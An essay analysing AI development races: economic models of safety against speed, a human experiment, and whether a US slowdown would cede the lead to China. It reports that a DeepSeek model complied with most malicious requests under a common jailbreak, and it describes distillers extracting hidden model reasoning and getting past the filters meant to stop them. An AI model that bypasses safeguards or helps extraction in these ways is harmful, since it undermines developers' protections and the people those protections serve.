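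Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, Bova and colleagues' formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1, μ = 1 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | Enmity 1, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 65% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shorten the typical gap between the best team and the next, and enmity does so because it gives the second team more reason to overtake. The right-hand column shows a race in which skill counts for more than cutting corners, so leads tend to be longer and the winner can take more safety precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model and finds that a more fragmented industry devotes more of its resources to speed.

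More information can also make matters worse. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the same payoffs lead each team to choose a safety level of μ ÷ (number of teams × enmity), again up to 1. For two teams with enmity of 1 and μ of 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when both teams know all the capabilities. With μ of 4, the chance of disaster is zero without this information and 23 per cent with it. When capabilities are known, the team that is behind can work out how much safety it would have to give up to win, and the leader has to give up some of its own to stay ahead.

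Because enmity raises the risk of disaster so much, Bova and colleagues studied a pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose two teams have enmity of 0.9 and both pledge half. If they rate donated money at 0.2 on the enmity scale, where 0 is as good as keeping it and 1 is as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.5. With μ of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 63 to 42 per cent. Their pledge binds only if every team signs, so no team loses by signing first.

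The model gives little support to the ceding-ground argument, because in the model having one fewer team always lowers the risk. If one of five teams withdrew, with enmity and μ both at 1, the risk would fall from 83 to 80 per cent. That result assumes that all the teams weigh danger and victory in the same way, so it doesn't cover the case where the most careful team leaves. The model also has each team choose only once, so no team can stop or respond to what a rival does. In many other games, the chance to respond makes co-operation possible.

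### Racing against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. We can think of the threshold as the most capable AI that safety research and institutions are ready for.

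While both companies stay at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once the more capable company is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk can be constant above the threshold or grow with the leader's distance from it. Because the risk depends on how far the leader has advanced, it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

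Until a disaster occurs, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how strongly a company's own progress increases its profit, and β measures how strongly its rival's progress reduces it. Because α is greater than β, both companies earn more when they advance together.

In an example with α = 1, β = 0.6 and g = 0.5, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and the companies start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 0.4. If both pace, keeping exactly to the threshold, they advance half as fast and their profits grow at 0.2. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits as much as an equal cut in their growth rate would, so joint pacing is worth more than joint racing once the hazard exceeds the difference between the two rates, 0.2 per unit of time.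 A hazard of 0.2 corresponds to an 18 per cent chance of disaster within one unit. In general, the cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

That cutoff compares two things the companies could do together, but it doesn't determine when racing stops being an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither company would gain by changing on its own, and Fudenberg and Koh mainly consider plans that depend only on the current positions of the companies and the threshold. Suppose a company is slightly ahead, has just reached the threshold, and faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader briefly slows to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the hazard during that time. But its own progress falls by half while its rival's doesn't, so it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α = 0.5. It gains only if the hazard is above 0.5, which corresponds to a 39 per cent chance of disaster per unit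 of time.

A company that slows down loses α for each unit of its own progress that it gives up. If its rival slows down too, the company recovers β for each unit that the rival gives up, which is why the two cutoffs differ.

The next table shows what the companies can expect on each side of the cutoffs, in multiples of the initial rate of profit, if they discount future profits at a rate of 0.5.

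| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 5.0 | Racing |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.4 | Pacing |

With a hazard of 0.1, both companies do best when both race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They do not take harm to the rest of the world into account, and an agreement between them would not help. The premise that rivals will not stop is strongest in this case. Even threats cannot sustain permanent joint pacing in this region. Fudenberg and Koh need an extra condition to rule out every other form of restraint. For these values of α and β, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 3.4, which means the companies must be very impatient.

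When the hazard is 0.3, the situation resembles the stag hunt. Both companies would prefer to pace, and each will if it expects the other to, but they can also get stuck in a race. A grim trigger, a plan to pace as long as the other company does and race forever after any departure, can keep them pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

At a hazard of 0.6, companies would not race in every situation, because a company with a lead would rather slow down. This result helps less when the companies are exactly level. If one of two level companies stops and the other continues, the frontier advances just as fast, so the company that stopped loses ground without reducing the risk.

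In the pacing equilibrium, the leader does better by ceding ground than by continuing to race. It slows down or pauses until the follower catches up, and then both pace together. Against a rival that never stops racing, the leader does worse by slowing down, though not always by much. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh with different numbers, a company with a small lead got 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396, or 1.5 per cent less, by pacing until its rival caught up and then racing.

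Companies that are already well above the threshold may race even in the pacing equilibrium, because while they wait for safety to catch up they still run the risk but their profits don't grow. With a hazard of 0.3 and the values used above, two evenly matched companies will pause if safety can catch up within about 0.64 units of time, and otherwise race. With a hazard of 0.6, they will wait up to 1.4 units. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to keep if the companies make it early.

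Faster safety research also helps because companies that keep to the threshold give up less growth, a benefit separate from solving technical problems sooner. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the upper cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25. If g stays at 0.5 but competition is fiercer, with β rising from 0.6 to 0.9 so that most of what one company gains comes from the other, the lower cutoff falls from 0.2 to 0.05. This is because companies that mainly take profit from each other have little to lose by slowing down together. The upper cutoff stays at 0.5, so a company whose rival is racing is as tempted to race as before.

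Nobody has measured α, β or the hazard, but revenue growth gives a rough idea of α − β. If the 4.7x growth that Todd found for 2025 came entirely from racing together, and profits grew as fast, α − β would be about 1.55 a year. The companies would then do better at half speed only if the hazard were above 0.77, or a 54 per cent chance of disaster each year. The true cutoff must be lower, because growth like that cannot last and better models are only one of its causes. Even so, companies that cared only about profit would prefer to slow down only if they believed the risk was very large.

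Real executives presumably care about more than profit, since a disaster of the kind Soares fears would kill them too. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if companies count any of the losses to society. The effects of the model's other simplifications are harder to guess. It has only two companies, and both know the hazard and the position of the threshold, while real companies disagree about these. It also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. If Christiano is right that researchers learn most from systems close to being dangerous, g would depend on the frontier, and a pause might slow safety as well.

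### What companies can see of each other

In the analysis so far, each company always knows its rival's capability. Real companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also considered a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. In this version, a company's capability produces profit and risk, and becomes visible to its rival, only after the delay.

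A company that has promised to pace can race in secret until its rival notices. If that delay lasts L units of time, the company builds a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may then start racing, but it cannot recover the lost ground, so the threat of retaliation deters less as the delay gets longer. In the example above, joint pacing fails at a hazard below 0.2, however short the delay. It survives a delay of up to 0.6 units of time with a hazard of 0.25, about 1.2 with a hazard of 0.3, and 2.9 with a hazard of 0.4. At 0.5 or above, it survives any delay, because each company would pace even if it could race unnoticed.

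A company may therefore gain by letting outsiders see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator" such as METR. But an evaluator shortens the delay only if its findings reach the company's rivals, and Anthropic's redactions kept much of METR's evidence from them. Rivals might learn enough from a summary that showed a company's pace but not its methods.

In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assumed that stopping is permanent and that the risk ends once both companies have stopped. With perfect information, neither company goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the percentage gain in profit from advancing while its rival stands still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. If it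 travels fairly quickly, both companies eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so the frontier goes further than it should while they wait for each other.

Whether companies stop depends on trust as well as information. Fudenberg and Koh added the possibility that a rival is irrational and will never stop. When the companies think this is likely, they race until disaster strikes. When they think it is very unlikely, two rational companies almost always stop. In between, either outcome is possible, and detecting a rival's stop faster can at first do harm, because a company that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for the rival to stop first. Even faster detection brings back the co-operative outcome.

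These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found information dangerous, but the models differ in what a company can do with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns how capable its rivals are and then makes its only decision, so it can use the knowledge only to work out how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company learns that its rival has sped up or stopped, and can respond. Disclosure is therefore most likely to help when companies have already said what they will do in response, and may do harm when it reveals only how close the race is.

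Customers can also reject a company's product if they learn it is unsafe. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a company that ignores safety may be found out, and it then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. If an unsafe company earned 2.4 in a round and a safe one earned 1, as in the experiment described next, the chance of exposure would have to be above 58 per cent to make safety the better choice.

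### How people behave in a simulated race

All these models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play a similar game for money. The design comes from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and costs more, and each company bears the risk of its own unsafe product.

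The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Pairs of participants played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

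The rules give players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59 points. If one chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and, even in the 90 per cent group, expect about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe in that group, they could expect fewer than seven points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with 60 per cent. Participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and the difference between the groups was about 0.03 standard deviations. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in each of the other groups. A separate test of how much risk people liked to take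 did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, allowing for the participant's own last choice and position. This fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, since a player with a dominant strategy has no reason to respond to what the other player did. But participants may also have been retaliating, or using early rounds to signal what they would do later.

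The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further behind increased the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one statistical model (p = 0.048) and by about a quarter in another (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. When previous choices are ignored, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance and warn that the patterns may not be causal.

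The experiment provides little evidence about shared disasters, because only a winner could suffer a setback, whereas in the models above a disaster ruins everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. Participants played for only a few pounds, couldn't talk to each other, and lacked a company's advisers and means of making promises.

One month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with human players in the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of choosing Unsafe ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. Each model tended to stick to a few patterns of play, while the human players showed all 11 patterns the researchers identified. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97 per cent of questions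 about the rules but only 22 per cent of questions about how a move changed the state of the race. Pham and colleagues therefore advise against treating a model's moves as strategy until tests have shown that the model can follow the game.

They also ran an evolutionary model of the game, in which players gradually adopt whatever has worked best. At its main setting, the model predicts that 99 per cent of choices will be Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it is 90 per cent. Participants' choices changed far less, from 64 to 56 per cent Unsafe. If companies respond to danger as weakly as these participants did, a growing risk of disaster will slow them down less sharply than the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's model suggest.

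## Whether an American slowdown would let China take the lead

Opponents of an American slowdown apply the ceding-ground argument to countries as well as companies. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and opponents argue that China will therefore carry on and take the lead if the United States slows down.

### How much slowing down a lead allows

In an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes his general rule from *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "Pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian rivals. If they slow down by more than that, Amodei wrote, projects linked to the Chinese Communist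 Party will pull ahead.

Suppose the United States leads China by seven months and China's pace doesn't change. If American development stopped completely, the lead would be gone in seven months. At half speed, the United States would lose half a month of lead every month, so the lead would last 14 months. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by restricting China's access to chips and to American models. At half speed, that lead would last two to four years.

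Anthropic wants such a lead partly because it fears that the Chinese government would use the most powerful AI for surveillance, repression and hacking. It also argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and make governments reluctant to regulate them. Chinese developers already seem to take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, but that doesn't affect the government's test.

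Politicians often put the claim more strongly. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". He added that companies should slow down if they want to. But a slowdown of a given length would shrink the American lead by the same amount whether Congress ordered it or companies chose it. A week before Johnson's remarks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

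Amodei's version allows a slowdown of limited length, while Sacks's slogan seems to rule out any slowdown. Which is closer to the truth depends on how large the American lead is and what China would do during the slowdown.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to a ChinaTalk article on what a slowdown would do to Chinese AI. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts it at three to six.

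The two countries look much closer on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The gap between the best American and Chinese models there had fallen to 2.7 per cent, from 17 per cent in 2023. War on the Rocks cites this figure, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as evidence that American leadership has weakened. But a small gap in score can take a long time to close, and voters may not notice the difference between two good answers to an everyday question.

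Even estimates in months can measure different things. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that the usual figure is backward-looking, measuring how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. The lead that matters for a slowdown is forward-looking, meaning how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides always move at the same speed, but the forward-looking lead is longer if the leader has accelerated and the follower hasn't. If American companies covered the last seven months of progress at twice their old speed, which is METR's rough estimate for Anthropic, a follower still moving at the old speed would need 14 months to cover the same ground.

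Release dates may also understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, while ChinaTalk reports some evidence that Chinese developers rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, bringing it to nine. The adjustment is the author's personal estimate, and outsiders have little data to improve on it.

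### How Chinese companies follow

Fast following is cheaper than leading because the follower can skip experiments that failed for others. The best-documented method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, often collected with prompts that exercise a particular skill, such as repairing software. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers also use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller versions of their own models. American companies object when a rival does it in breach of their terms of service.

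In April, Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate about the most detailed report of such a breach. Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which had used over 24,000 accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself. Anthropic later attributed another 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba. In September, Bloomberg reports, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese companies of the same practice and said that the Chinese government may have known.

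Chinese companies can follow in several other ways:

- They can adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, which saves compute.
- They can buy specialised training data, and the simulated tasks on which models practise, a few months after American companies do and for much less.
- They can read published research and hear about unpublished work from people in the industry.
- They can use American models as research assistants.
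- Spies can steal trade secrets or the trained models themselves.

Only distillation leaves much of a record at the American companies, so estimates of its effect are better than estimates of the rest, though still poor.

### What the difference in compute predicts

The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, has estimated that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 months of the American lead. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the method, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP based the 6.5-month figure on the limited evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's own experiments.

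A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months therefore takes two doublings, or four times as many chips, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours uses. The growth rates from earlier give a similar result. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 16-fold increase takes just over 12 months, and at 30x a year it takes just under ten.

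The next table extends the calculation to other compute ratios. The last column assumes that following always recovers half of the lead, as IFP estimates it does now.

| American compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Lead after China recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 32x | 16.3 months | 8.1 months |
| 16x | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8x | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4x | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
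| 2x | 3.3 months | 1.6 months |

The predicted lead of 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's seven, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because unreleased models could make the true lead longer. If it is nine months, following American companies has recovered only four of the 13 months, and Chinese companies depend on it less than IFP thinks. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the lag has stayed steady because Chinese developers repeatedly distill American models and release their own, but a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag.

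Some of the difference could also come from Chinese companies using compute more efficiently. A ChinaTalk article questions this, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that companies with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better methods. American companies can also adopt Chinese discoveries.

### Two kinds of slowdown

ChinaTalk considers two policies. In one, American companies develop models as before but wait longer to release them. In the other, the government limits what goes into development, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research.

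If American companies delayed releases by six months and Chinese progress didn't depend on those releases, the gap between the two countries' released models would fall from seven months to one. If Chinese companies needed the releases and lost six months of progress without them, the gap would stay at seven. Their loss can't exceed what they gain from following American releases, which IFP estimates at about 6.5 months. The following figures are arithmetic rather than forecasts, and show the gap once the delay has had its full effect.

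| Extra delay before American releases | Gap if China's pace is independent | Gap if China loses all it can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 1.5 months |

These are gaps between released models. The best unreleased models would still be American in every row, and further ahead of China's in the right-hand column than they are today. A release delay is therefore unlikely to end the US lead in capability, but American companies could lose customers, and with less revenue they would eventually have fewer chips. ChinaTalk expects the American companies to lose revenue but thinks it would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. That seems less certain in the cases where Chinese companies would be selling models nearly as good as the best available.

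If the United States halved the compute of its leading companies, its advantage would fall by one doubling, from 16x to 8x. This would shorten the lead from compute alone by 3.25 months. If following still saved China 6.5 months, the remaining lead would also fall by 3.25 months, from 6.5 to about three. If following instead saved China half of whatever the lead is, the remaining lead would fall by only about 1.6 months. The second assumption is plausible because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

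Unlike a one-off cut, a policy that slows the growth of American compute sets the US back further each year it lasts. If American compute stopped growing while China's grew 5x a year, a 16x advantage would disappear in about 21 months, though China is short of chips and might not manage that rate. The months in these calculations also depend on the pace of progress. If AI assistance doubles the pace in both countries, each doubling of compute equals half as many months of progress.

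The same reasoning changes the estimate of how long the United States could go at half speed before losing its lead. If Chinese companies kept up their present pace even as the United States slowed, they would catch up after 14 months. But copying a leader can't take them past it. To overtake, they would have to rely on their own compute, which on IFP's estimate would leave them 13 months behind. From there, they would need 26 months to pass the United States if it went at half speed. The actual figure is probably between 14 and 26 months, because ideas already copied stay useful.

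### Limits on distillation

The American companies have already put some of their measures against distillation in place. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated filters to spot attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

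If these measures work, they will widen the American lead, but they will also weaken the case that the United States can delay releases without losing ground. A Chinese company that can no longer learn much from American models is slowed little when those models come out later, so its pace moves towards the "independent" column above. The United States would then have a larger lead, but it would lose that lead faster during a delay.

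These defences may not keep working. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a great deal when trained on the reconstructed reasoning. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its agentic coding ability less well, because customers can still see most of the steps it takes. Software either passes its tests or fails them, so a follower can train on the visible steps and then improve its own model by trial and error. Agentic coding is also the skill most useful for automating AI research.

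### What chip controls have achieved

US export controls are meant to limit China's compute directly. They cover the most advanced AI chips, the machines for making them and the fast memory they need. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls. But leading American companies have only 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, because much of China's compute comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027.

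Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fall just below the legal limit, and get others from smugglers. They get the most by renting, because US law restricts the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Chinese companies rent much more capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

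RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have slowed China substantially despite late and patchy enforcement. It says competitive Chinese models are still unsurprising, because the controls burden the whole industry more than any single training run. A company can gather enough chips to train one good model and still lack the chips to run it for millions of customers or to test many ideas at once. AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

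Better enforcement can reduce China's access to chips. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The biggest remaining gap in the controls is that Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres, though ChinaTalk notes that the United States may soon close it. If rented chips supplied half of the leading Chinese companies' compute, losing them would double the American advantage in compute and add about 3.25 months to the lead from compute alone. The real share may be quite different, and companies that lost access to foreign data centres would look for other sources.

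Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* compares these effects with the cost of safety rules. The post estimates that the rules under discussion when it was written, such as published safety policies and tests for dangerous abilities, would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training, and the next round perhaps another 1 per cent. Together they would reduce an American compute advantage of 10x to 9.8x, which is about three days of lead on IFP's scaling. The post also cites an IFP projection that letting China buy a more advanced Nvidia chip would cut the American advantage in compute added in 2026 from at least 10x to about 2x. If the advantage in total compute also fell to 2x, America would lose more than seven months of lead.

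The comparison weakens the case of politicians who cite China to oppose modest safety rules, particularly if they also favour selling chips to China. Both Astral Codex Ten and 80,000 Hours make this charge against Sacks. Nvidia replies that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The comparison doesn't support a real slowdown, because halving the pace of progress would set American developers back far more than a 2 per cent rise in training costs would.

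### Whether China is racing for general AI

China's official programmes put more weight on using AI than on building AGI, whereas people who say China would carry on regardless of an American slowdown usually assume it is trying to build AGI first. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan describes the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative as aimed at bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government services. He adds that China's military and security agencies want AI for attack and defence.

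In Astral Codex Ten's reading, China is deliberately accepting a lag of a year or two in models while it builds up its chip industry over about ten years, and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, factories and weapons sooner. The blog argues that a government that expected superintelligence would not tolerate such a lag. It names Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as a notable exception to Chinese scepticism about superintelligence.

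The Chinese government's handling of chips fits this account. When the United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would presumably have let them buy all they could. Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled chips and distilled American models on a large scale, so they clearly want models near the frontier. Anthropic cites the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors as evidence that the Chinese government is highly motivated to lead. One would also expect that spending from a country that wants its own chips and a productive industry.

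In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They note that China shows neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and that its statements don't obviously suggest it is trying to get there first. They limit their conclusion to what China says and does in public. A secret programme would leave less evidence, although one large enough to matter would need a great many chips.

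The United States could lose its lead by slowing down even if China has no plan to win a race to AGI. Chinese companies that want good products will keep improving their models, and they could overtake American companies without aiming to. China's aims have more bearing on how quickly it would put extra resources into AI if it saw a chance to get ahead, and on whether it might agree to slow down too.

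Chinese reactions to the American debate have shown suspicion. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who believe that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal both aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said, "No company will actually slow down," and thought each company wanted the others to slow while it kept going. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman said that fear-mongering and vicious competition would hamper efforts to govern AI. State media choose whom to quote, so the article is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think.

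Amodei combined his call for pacing with a call for tighter controls on chips and distillation. He needs these controls so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead to China, but they also give China some reason to doubt that the slowdown is a safety measure.

### Talks between the two governments

In the 2025 interview, Amodei supported trying to co-operate with China but was sceptical. He understood that China had shown little interest in earlier American approaches, and he thought only compelling evidence of danger to both countries would make them hold back. Without such evidence, he thought agreements might make things perhaps 10 per cent safer.

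The governments have since begun to talk about AI risk. In mid-September 2026, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the United States was open to discussing shared risks in talks that weekend, shortly before a meeting between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Washington would propose a way for the two countries to alert each other in an AI emergency.

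Such a system could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds or show either how fast the other is progressing. An agreement to slow down would require much more, and Rendall and colleagues ask whether the countries could verify one and would accept the monitoring it required. They add that better methods may in the long run let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any ban difficult to enforce. China is also pursuing its own approach to international rules, and Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes it as building a rival governance body.

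### How belief in a race can start one

In a stag hunt, each side races if it expects the other to, so a false belief about a rival can start a race. Rendall and colleagues fear this could happen with AI. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

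Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from light regulation and government support. Rendall and colleagues compare them with past groups that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. The "missile gap" is a well-known example. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it enlarged its missile force anyway.

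The comparison with Soviet missiles is limited because American estimates of those missiles were badly wrong, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese companies publish. Tests show these models are a few months behind American ones. The uncertainty is about China's intentions and what it would do if the United States slowed down.

Qian thinks that fear distorts how Americans judge China's prospects even when the measurements are clear. Qian's essay collects "but China" claims, which cite a Chinese advantage as a reason not to slow down. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Another is that China's surveillance gives it better data. Qian replies that companies in both countries train their models mostly on the same internet, which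 is largely Western, since only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese. American companies also use a growing share of their compute for later stages of training, which need specialised data that surveillance doesn't supply.

Qian's answer on talent is less complete. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. This shows that few went back, but the figure leaves out people who never moved abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work. Still, Qian is probably right that such a slow change would make little difference during a slowdown of a year or two.

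### The case against racing, and replies to it

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of racing, building on *Against racing to AGI*, which two of them wrote. The first is that a country that starts a race may lose it. The second is war. Governments might hand more military decisions to AI, misjudge who is stronger or fear that a rival is about to gain a permanent advantage. They might then strike early, or take risks in a crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking is based. The third, which Grace also raised, is that people lose control of the AI and nobody wins.

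The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, so there would be less reason for a first strike. Rendall and colleagues answer that governments might still attack if they wrongly feared that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. They also acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive attack less likely.

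*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could dominate the loser completely. If it couldn't, there is less to gain from winning, and a Chinese lead would be less dangerous. This weakens the fear that makes Americans reluctant to slow down, though it doesn't show that they would be indifferent to falling behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most direct reply to the case against racing when he argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would give it time for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence and that Washington could then impose a safety regime or disarm China without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. Their main objection is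 that Aschenbrenner assumes the United States would use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Amodei's plan relies on the same assumption, but aims to get the lead mainly by holding China back rather than by going faster. Chip controls leave more time for safety than acceleration would, because they widen the gap without bringing dangerous systems closer. They could also persuade China that it is in a race. Astral Codex Ten rejects the idea of selling chips to keep China calm, arguing that China is already determined to make its own. But China might still respond differently if the American lead grew from seven months to two years.

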